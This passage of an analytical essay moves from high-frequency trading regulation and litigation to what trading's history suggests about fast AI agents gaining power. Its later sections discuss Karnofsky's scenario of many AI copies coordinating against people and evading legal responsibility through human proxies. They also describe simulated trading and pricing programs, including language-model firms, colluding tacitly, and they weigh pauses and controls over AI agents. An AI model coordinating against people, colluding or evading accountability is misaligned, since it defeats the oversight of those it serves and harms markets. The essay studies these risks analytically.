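The Canadian exchange Alpha introduced such a delay in 2015, holding most incoming orders for one to three milliseconds but exempting orders that could only add quotes. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that market makers on Alpha avoided losses and that trading elsewhere became more expensive, but researchers at the Bank of Canada found no change in trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate.

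US regulators have been wary of these designs. In February 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by Cboe, an exchange company, to impose a four-millisecond delay only on orders that take quotes. The SEC held that Cboe had not shown that the delay would treat traders fairly.

### Cancellation fees and transaction taxes

A fee on cancellations would affect high-frequency firms, which cancel most of their orders, but it would fall more heavily on market makers than on snipers. Market makers have to change their quotes constantly, while snipers can wait for a quote worth taking. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that quote updates make up about 95% of order-book events in the United States.

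Suppose an exchange charges one cent per message. A market maker that updates its quotes 50 times for every trade pays 50 cents per trade, half of what it earns on 100 shares with a half-spread of one cent. A sniper that needs five attempts to win a race pays five cents. The fee makes quoting less profitable relative to sniping, so market makers will probably widen their spreads or update their quotes less often. Less frequent updates would leave more stale quotes for the sniper.

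Evidence from Canada and Italy fits this argument. In April 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging firms according to their share of all messages, including cancellations. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that message traffic fell by about 30% and that the spread widened by 9%. In the same year the Italian stock exchange began charging firms that sent too many orders per trade, and Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne found that liquidity worsened there too.

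A transaction tax takes a percentage of every trade, no matter who arrives first. France introduced one in August 2012, at 0.2% (20 basis points) of the price of shares in large French companies. That is about 17 times the average gain in a London race, so the tax would have stopped nearly all snipers if it had applied to them. It would also have stopped most market making, because the margins are similar.

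France avoided this by exempting market makers and taxing only what a buyer still held at the end of the day, so a firm that bought and sold the same number of shares before the close owed nothing. France also taxed cancelled orders at 0.01%, but only above a high threshold, and that tax exempted market making and covered only firms operating in France. Italy followed in 2013 with a similar tax on share purchases and a 0.02% tax on orders changed or cancelled within half a second, again above a threshold.

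Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann studied the French tax in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017. They found that trading volume fell and shares moved from short-term to long-term investors. Liquidity declined along with volume, and they found no evidence that driving out short-term traders improves a market. Fast firms that owed no tax could still lose business because their customers traded less.

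### Citadel Securities against IEX

Firms that profit from speed also try to influence the rules. Budish explains that they have more reason to do so than investors do, because races cost each investor about half a basis point per trade, too little to notice, but are worth billions of dollars a year to a few firms.

Citadel Securities has twice asked a court to overturn the SEC's approval of an IEX product, and lost both times. The first case concerned D-Limit, a type of share order that IEX's software reprices when it predicts that the market price is about to change. The SEC approved it in 2020, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the approval in 2022. The court described latency arbitrage as "less like an actual trade than a surcharge imposed on market participants".

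In the second case, decided in September 2025, the SEC approved an options exchange with the same 350-microsecond delay. Stale quotes are a bigger problem in options because each stock has so many options. US exchanges list about 1.5 million options, compared with 11,000 stocks. IEX told the SEC that the number of options market makers had fallen and that their spreads had almost doubled in a decade.

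Citadel Securities, which accounts for about 30% of trading in US share options, disputed that latency arbitrage was a problem in that market and argued that IEX's software would not target it accurately. Its lawyer, Eugene Scalia, told the judges that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The argument has some substance, since the SEC itself had acknowledged that the design directly benefits some market makers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange*.

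The court rejected every part of the challenge on 29 May 2026. In October OCC, which clears US options trades, announced that it would clear trades for the new exchange (OCC, 2026). The court's ruling does not settle the economic argument. Its figure of more than $5 billion a year in investor losses relies on the worldwide estimate by Aquilina and colleagues, who extrapolated from nine weeks of London share trading and did not include options.

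### The dealer rule and the 2022 proposals

Two larger SEC initiatives failed, though speed traders were not their only opponents. In February 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have required more firms to register as dealers if they regularly supplied liquidity, particularly in US government bonds. Registration brings capital requirements and inspections, so the rule would have raised costs for firms that had avoided registering, without slowing anyone's trading.

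Hedge fund and cryptocurrency groups sued, and a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that November, holding that the SEC had exceeded its authority. The SEC appealed, then dropped the appeal in February 2025, after the change of administration.

In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew two of its December 2022 stock-market proposals. One would have made wholesalers expose many orders from small investors to auctions before filling them. This threatened the retail business of Citadel Securities and Virtu, where a further gain in speed is worth little. The other would have set new standards for how brokers find the best price. The two firms had lobbied against the auction plan, but the SEC dropped 14 proposals on the same day, many of them unrelated to trading firms, so the 2024 election probably mattered more than any one company's lobbying.

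The same SEC approved IEX's options exchange three months later and defended the approval in court against Citadel Securities. A government that favours lighter regulation will not necessarily side with the fastest firms.

Another part of the 2022 package, which became a rule in 2024, cut the fee that exchanges may charge for taking a quote and reduced the minimum price step for many shares. A smaller step makes speed less valuable, because a firm can get ahead of the queue by offering a slightly better price. The court challenge came from exchanges that wanted to protect their fees and the rebates those fees pay for, not from trading firms that wanted to keep winning races. Cboe lost its case in October 2025 (Sommers, Feith and Archer, 2025, *DC Circ. Decision Reaffirms SEC Authority Post-Loper Bright*).

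In 2026 the SEC proposed ending the rule that stops shares from trading at a worse price than another exchange is offering, with comments due by 17 August, according to PolicyRisk's *IEX Joins the Line Updating Rules for Texas Exchange*. Under the rule, brokers have to respect IEX's displayed prices. Without it, they could more easily ignore an exchange that delays their orders, and a new exchange that ran batch auctions would find it harder to attract business by offering better prices.

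### India's order against Jane Street

On 3 July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, temporarily barred Jane Street from its markets and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million) in what it called unlawful gains. SEBI accused the firm of manipulating an index of bank shares on days when options on the index expired.

SEBI's main example was Jane Street's trading on 17 January 2024. It alleged that the firm bought bank shares and futures heavily in the morning, which pushed up the index, while building a much larger options position that would gain if the index fell. The firm then allegedly sold the shares and futures. By SEBI's calculation, it lost about 0.6 billion rupees on them and made 7.3 billion on the options. Jane Street denies manipulation and says its trades were ordinary arbitrage on a gap between two prices that ought to agree.

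The alleged scheme depended on the size of the positions, not on reacting in microseconds, so the case is weak evidence about speed. It is better evidence about access to markets, because a firm that had made billions of dollars in India had to stop trading there at once, before any final finding against it. Jane Street deposited the money, and SEBI lifted the ban later that month but warned the firm not to repeat the trading pattern. In September 2025 Jane Street appealed to a tribunal, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents the firm needed for its defence. The July order was interim and did not establish whether the firm had broken the law, and the tribunal had not decided the appeal by the end of 2025.

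### China's limits on fast trading

China has gone further by limiting fast trading itself. Investors there generally cannot sell shares on the day they buy them, so a market maker that might buy and sell the same 100 shares dozens of times a day in New York would have to hold them overnight in China. Exchanges also watch for programs that submit or cancel orders very rapidly. Under rules that took effect in July 2025, an account counts as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in a second or 20,000 in a day, and exchanges may charge it more.

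These limits have not removed the value of speed. Guo and colleagues studied the Shenzhen exchange from July 2023 to October 2025 and treated orders priced exactly at the best available quote as a sign of fast trading. Ordinary investors typically see prices that update every three to six seconds, while firms with full data can follow every change. In one example, the order book changed 22 times in 50 milliseconds.

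The researchers also studied the market's opening minutes, when congestion delays data for some shares more than for others. When the data for a group of shares began to arrive sooner, fast traders took more quotes in those shares. Prices varied more over short periods, and traders who had posted quotes lost more to better-timed traders, although pricing errors fell modestly. Guo and colleagues argue that China's rules discourage fast firms from market making and push them towards taking other people's quotes. If so, the restrictions have suppressed market making, the more useful side of high-frequency trading, and left much of the sniping.

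China has also acted against colocation. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that regulators were having brokers remove clients' servers from exchanges' data centres, and that the Shanghai Futures Exchange had given brokers weeks to move the fastest clients' servers. Fast chips and short cables lose much of their value if the exchange no longer lets a firm install them nearby.

Such an order hurts the fastest firms most if slower rivals were already outside the building. But unless the exchange makes every outside connection equally long, firms will still have a reason to compete for the nearest site, as they once did for a field across the road from CME's data centre.

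## What the record suggests about AI that acts faster than people

A regulator can take away most of a trading firm's speed at once by ordering its servers out of an exchange's building. Some of the concern about advanced AI involves systems that nobody could slow down so easily. In one version of this concern, an AI makes only the kinds of plans a capable person would make, but gains great power by carrying them out faster, on a larger scale and without rest. High-frequency trading offers some evidence, because its machines carried out ordinary plans that a person could have made.

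### Who argues from speed, and who doubts it

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's better-known scenarios also involve greater intelligence. As Holden Karnofsky summarises them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, an AI makes better plans than people could, manipulates them, develops advanced weapons and quickly generates vast wealth.

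Karnofsky thinks that AI could defeat humanity without any of these superior abilities, mainly because there could be so many copies of it. Training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and run more copies. If they coordinated against people, they could win without any of them being smarter or quicker than a skilled person.

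Karnofsky mentions trading as one way for the copies to raise money, but says it is hard to know how quickly they could raise it. The trading industry's revenue gives a rough limit. Crisil estimated that trading firms outside the banks had revenue of $114 billion in 2025, or $380 for each of 300 million copies. A small group of copies could become very rich on a tenth of that total, but 300 million would have to get most of their income from other work.

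The best-known doubters, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describe a long chain of causes between a new AI capability and its effects on society in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Companies have to turn a model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Each stage has its own speed limits. Many of these lie outside the AI system, so improving the system does not remove them. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the downsides of not modernising it are plain.

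Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that fast calculation helps equally with every task. It gives a computer a decisive advantage in chess, but they expect trained people with simple tools to come close to the best possible result in forecasting elections, because most of the remaining error is due to chance.

AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users will set the pace, even if hospitals and courts are cautious. It considers AI laboratories, governments and armed forces the most important users. A laboratory faces little regulation and can immediately use a new model for its own research. A sufficiently capable AI might then help to remove other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to reduce bureaucracy.

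The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether speed limits constrain the organisations that matter most, and less about whether such limits exist. Stock exchanges adopted fast machines almost completely within about two decades, so they show what can happen once slow adoption is no longer the obstacle.

### What writers on AI take from trading

*Artificial Financial Intelligence* (Magnuson, 2020) counts high-frequency traders among the real-world examples of AI's impact on finance. Writers on AI risk more often cite the industry in connection with the crash of 6 May 2010, which they treat as evidence about accidents.

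Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat the crash as a feedback loop between trading programs. Feedback loops also occur in ecology and military conflicts, but a flash crash is faster. Competition pushes firms to use programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, which leaves those people less time to react when something goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues expect more such instability as fast AI agents spread. They also note that, at least in some mathematical models, a few fast parts can cause sudden shifts in an otherwise slow system.

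The best-supported explanation of the crash starts with a mutual fund's large sale, not with high-frequency firms, and the fund's program sold exactly as instructed. Other accounts claim more than the evidence supports. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) says automated trading algorithms are thought to have triggered the crash, and an article in Lawfare says a few algorithms "misread" the market.

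*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control over AI. Markets adopted automated trading over years and then collapsed within minutes, so a slow spread of AI could also end in a sudden disaster. The crash is a useful precedent for this timing but a weaker one for loss of control, because a short trading pause was probably enough to start the recovery.

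*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the new danger is the speed and scale of feedback loops outside high-frequency trading. For example, thousands of AI agents might shop on behalf of consumers. If one seller cut its price slightly, all the agents would switch to it within seconds. The seller would then run short and raise its price, and they would all leave again. The agents would make the market unstable even though each one acted sensibly.

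Tomašev and colleagues come closest to using high-frequency trading as evidence about power. They suggest that people's AI assistants may one day bargain with each other constantly, in what they call high-frequency negotiation. Early studies found that more capable assistants got better deals for their users. The researchers warn that small differences between assistants could add up to large inequalities because assistants could negotiate far more often than people do.

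### Four premises

The trading record suggests that being thousands of times faster than a person need not bring much lasting power. That inference depends on four features of the market:

- The prize had a ceiling. A faster sniper could not make prices jump more often.
- Gains depended on a firm's rank, so getting faster in absolute terms was worth little if rivals did the same.
- Several rivals were about equally fast, so none of them could count on winning.
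- An exchange or a regulator could slow a trader down or shut it out.

An AI system in business, research or politics would face the same limits only to the extent that these features carry over.

### Where the prize can grow

Some business resembles sniping in this respect. A household that spends $40,000 a year and gets prices 0.5% lower through a better AI assistant saves $200. The assistant could negotiate a thousand times as often without saving much more, because the household still spends $40,000. This is a reason to doubt that frequent negotiation alone would make people's fortunes diverge. A company that spends $10 billion would save $50 million at the same rate, but only because it spends more.

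Research differs from sniping because one result can make the next easier to get, whereas a sniper's win doesn't make the next prize larger. Suppose that a laboratory's AI agents design battery materials and that each completed project makes later ones 5% more productive. Ten projects in a row would multiply the laboratory's productivity by about 1.6, and fifty would multiply it by more than 11. A laboratory that completed fifty projects in the time its rival needed for ten would end up about seven times as productive as the rival.

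The example assumes that the agents can finish projects quickly. A battery that has to last ten years needs long tests, and a faster computer cannot speed up the charging and discharging much without changing the test. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Each round of learning to drive required tests on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous.

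AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the task itself doesn't require decades. An AI that learned as much from each trial as a person does would need far fewer trials. This is a good answer where the delay comes from the number of trials, but it helps less where a single trial takes a long time, as with the battery.

The limit on the prize is the premise that carries over least reliably from trading to AI. Extra capital did not enlarge a sniper's prize, but Karnofsky's copies could spend their earnings on computers to run more copies, as long as somebody would sell them the computers and buy their work.

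### First place and absolute speed

In Sweden, a 12,000-fold range of reaction times went with only about a fivefold difference in revenue, partly because races pay for rank.

In most work, absolute speed is valuable too. Suppose a factory's machines keep stopping, and an AI agent finds the fault in an hour when an engineer would have needed a week. The factory gains nearly a week of output, even if a competitor's agent solves a similar problem in half an hour. Competition may later pass some of that gain on to customers. Likewise, if a medical laboratory finds a treatment a year sooner, patients benefit for that year whether or not another laboratory was close behind.

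Some political contests, such as elections, have only one winner, but a campaign does not win just by finishing its work first. Speed helps when it lets a campaign answer an accusation before voters make up their minds, but answering even sooner adds little.

The rewards of speed depend on rank, which is also not always reassuring. A race that gives nearly everything to whoever comes first is safe only if the prize is small or another race follows soon. In a trading race, the prize is about £2. But if the first laboratory to reach some AI capability could use it to keep all the others from catching up, a lead of a few weeks might decide a great deal.

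### Rivals with the same machines

Rival companies can often rent the same AI model, which should keep them about as equal as trading firms in the same data centre. But the laboratory that develops a model can use it before offering it to anyone else.

Equality also existed only among the leaders in trading. Slower traders could afford to stay behind because races cost them so little.

Being slow could do more harm in politics than in trading. Suppose a government department allows 60 days for comments on a new pollution rule. An industry group's AI agents read every submission as it arrives, find the strongest arguments against the industry and answer each one before the deadline. A residents' association run by volunteers meets twice in that time. If the department relies on what it receives, the industry may get the rule it wants for ten years. The residents could use AI agents too, and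 might benefit more from them because they had no paid staff before. But they would have to know about the rule, afford the agents and trust what the agents write.

Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single one can dominate. He answers that this balance does not help if the AI systems have different goals from people and coordinate with each other. He assumes from the start of the essay that they would coordinate. High-frequency firms' programs competed for their owners, and nothing in the trading record suggests that the programs worked together against those owners. However, a study of simulated trading shows that programs can learn to compete less hard than expected.

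### Trading algorithms that learned to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a small group of traders repeatedly receives private information about what an asset is worth. The more heavily they trade on that information, the closer the price moves to the asset's true value and the less they earn on each share. As a group they would earn most by all trading cautiously, but any one trader could then gain by trading more.

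In a simplified example of the incentive, two traders know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its price. Every 100 shares they buy between them raises the price both pay by one cent.

| Trader A buys | Trader B buys | Price rises by | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 8 cents | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| 300 | 300 | 6 cents | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| 450 | 300 | 7.5 cents | $20.25 | $13.50 |

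Ordinary competition leads to the first row, where neither trader can gain by changing only its own order. Both would earn more in the second row, but A could then make an extra $2.25 by buying 450 shares. If B responds by buying 400 shares in each of the next two rounds, A can make at most $16 a round instead of $18. A therefore loses at least $4 over those two rounds, more than the $2.25 it gained by cheating.

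Dou and colleagues had programs make the traders' decisions using Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table estimating how much each size of order would earn in each situation, defined by the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's value. The program usually chose the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, and it corrected the table after each result. The random choices became rarer over time. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

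They still learned to trade cautiously and earned more than competing traders would, in two different ways.

When other people did little random trading, the programs could learn from prices. Heavy trading paid well at first because the opponents were choosing at random, but profits fell once all the programs traded heavily. By experimenting occasionally, the programs then learned that smaller orders paid better in rounds after a modest price move. Once they all placed smaller orders, prices kept moving modestly and the pattern continued. After a large move they returned to heavy trading, which punished any program that had broken the pattern. Economists had long known this strategy from theories about rational traders. The strategy also requires many investors who do not react to news about the asset's value.

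When other people's trading made prices too noisy to reveal what a rival had done, the programs limited their trading because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program places a large order when other people happen to be buying, so it pays too much. It lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If a large order happens to do well instead, the program places more of them, and the results soon correct its estimate. Mistakes that favour caution therefore last longer than mistakes that favour heavy trading. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast with the "artificial intelligence" of the strategy that relies on prices.

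Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about blame, but there were still extra profits. Dou and colleagues use the word for the outcome. They see the lack of any agreement as the problem for regulators, because competition law is enforced by looking for communication or shared intent.

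The study challenges the assumption that gains disappear once several rivals have equally good machines, but it is less clear how far this applies to high-frequency trading. In a race for a stale quote, a firm that holds back leaves the whole profit to a rival, so it has little to gain from restraint. Firms that trade on similar forecasts over minutes or hours face a choice much more like the one in the simulation, and such trading has become more important since 2019.

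Revenue fell between 2009 and 2017, which is hard to reconcile with successful collusion across the industry. The high profits since then have simpler explanations, including turbulent markets, more capital and better forecasts. The simulation also uses a basic learning method and a fixed group of traders. A newcomer that could tell bad luck from a bad strategy would profit from the programs' excessive caution, and the programs would not have learned to punish it.

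Similar results have appeared in simulations of other industries. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews work in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing sellers and kept those prices above the competitive level without communicating. In another study, firms run by language models with a lasting memory divided several product markets among themselves, though they could not message each other.

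How well the pricing programs kept prices high depended partly on timing and on what they could observe. In the example, A earns an extra $2.25 only until B notices. If B checks prices once a month, A can profit from cheating for a month, but if B checks every second, A gains almost nothing. Faster rivals might therefore find it easier to keep profits high. Holding back in one market would still take much less coordination than the joint plan to overpower people that Karnofsky has in mind.

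### Who could slow an AI agent down

An exchange can stop a trader because every order passes through its computer and carries the name of a firm responsible for it. CME's pause in 2010 and India's ban on Jane Street both relied on this. Advisor Perspectives (2026) recommends automatic trading halts for AI-driven markets because they give people time to step in. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses for AI agents in general when their behaviour goes outside set limits. They also suggest limiting how many agents interact and controlling when developers update them.

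It is less clear who would enforce a pause outside a market. Suppose a property company's AI agents negotiate leases with 2,000 landlords by email. The messages pass through many email services and law offices, and none of them sees all the messages. The company has the most control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations give each agent access only to approved tools and services. A bank could also refuse the agents' payments, and a cloud provider could shut off the computers they run on, but each would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

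Aldridge points out that AI agents have common technical standards for using tools, making payments and proving identity, but none for deciding who gets a scarce resource. An exchange has a rule for this, so a regulator can make speed less valuable by changing it, but landlords who each choose tenants in their own way have no shared rule to change.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against relying on a single point of control to stop dangerous AI from spreading, because the effort fails completely if that control fails. They prefer many separate defences across society. Trading had both kinds of protection, since exchanges could stop a trader, and brokers and trading firms had their own limits.

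Legal responsibility also restrained trading firms. Courts could reach their owners, staff and money, so a firm that failed to control its programs expected to be penalized. The same holds for a company that uses AI agents openly. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems avoid legal responsibility by recruiting people to rent servers for them or by making it look as if they still work for their owners. No high-frequency program could plan anything like this, so the trading record provides no evidence of how well existing controls would handle it.

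AI agents may also include fewer independent actors. High-frequency firms kept their programs secret from their rivals, while AI agents may belong to millions of users but run on a handful of models. Hammond and colleagues warn that such agents could share weaknesses and react to the same signals in the same way. Lawfare reports that Gary Gensler, a former SEC chairman, predicted that people will trace some future financial crisis to one model or data source that everyone relied on. On 6 May 2010, many firms stopped trading for similar reasons even though they had written their programs separately.

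### Reflexes and whole tasks

High-frequency trading made reactions faster, but the fastest trading chips could only send orders that somebody had prepared in advance. Current AI agents speed up whole tasks. For example, an agent can read a request for a program, write it, test it and correct the errors before reporting back. Faster reactions are valuable only where reacting quickly earns money, whereas nearly every organisation has tasks it would like to finish sooner, so AI is potentially far more powerful than the trading programs were.

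On the other hand, most human projects involve a lot of waiting. Suppose opening a warehouse takes 500 days, with 50 spent on desk work such as plans, contracts and applications, and 450 on permits, construction and deliveries. If AI agents do the desk work 100 times faster, it takes half a day and the warehouse opens after 450.5 days, about 10% sooner. Making the agents another 100 times faster would save less than half a day more.

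An electronic trade involves almost no such waiting. It needs no permit, delivery or signature before it happens, and trading firms could shorten nearly every remaining delay with better cables, radios and chips. This is one reason trading could become a thousand times faster. The closest equivalent is work done entirely on computers, such as writing software.

Agents that finish the desk work for one warehouse in half a day can partly make up for the waiting by starting on the next while the first permit is pending. In the 500 days that one planner would need for the desk work on ten warehouses, they could do it for a thousand. The company would then need a thousand sites, the money to build on them and enough builders, and the permit office would have a thousand applications to read. These constraints, rather than planning speed, would limit how much the company could build, and whoever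 controls land, money or permits would gain bargaining power over the owner of the agents.

Working without rest adds less than speed or scale. A program can work all 168 hours of a week, about four times as many as a full-time employee. That is valuable, but much less so than a hundredfold gain in speed or several hundred million copies.

Science falls between software and warehouses in how much it has to wait for physical work and for people. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to speed up the cycle of ideas and experiments, but they note that experiments use materials and energy, and sometimes need people's time and consent. AI research probably involves less waiting than most sciences because its experiments run on computers, though these can still take weeks and use a great deal of expensive hardware. AI Futures Project expects the fastest progress in AI research, which is also where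 the comparison with trading is weakest.

### How much one industry can prove

The firms that led high-frequency trading and then lost their independence show that running an ordinary plan thousands of times faster does not always bring lasting power. They don't show that it never does, and Hudson River Trading's later growth is consistent with the view that a firm can build on a lead in speed.

The evidence should shift a less extreme opinion only moderately. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that speed alone leads to lasting power in half of all fields or in none. Learning that speed fell short in one randomly chosen field should raise their probability of "none" from 50% to about 67%.

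High-frequency trading is an unusual case. Few other businesses have rewarded such small differences in speed, which makes its modest gains stronger evidence. But few others have had such a firm limit on the total profit available or such powerful gatekeepers, and both would have kept the gains modest anyway. The record is therefore most informative about AI agents that compete for a fixed supply of something under one operator's rules, such as agents that bid for advertising space or buy concert tickets. It is much less informative about a laboratory whose AI makes the next round of research faster, because there the total gains can grow and the laboratory can benefit from speed even if its rivals are just as fast.
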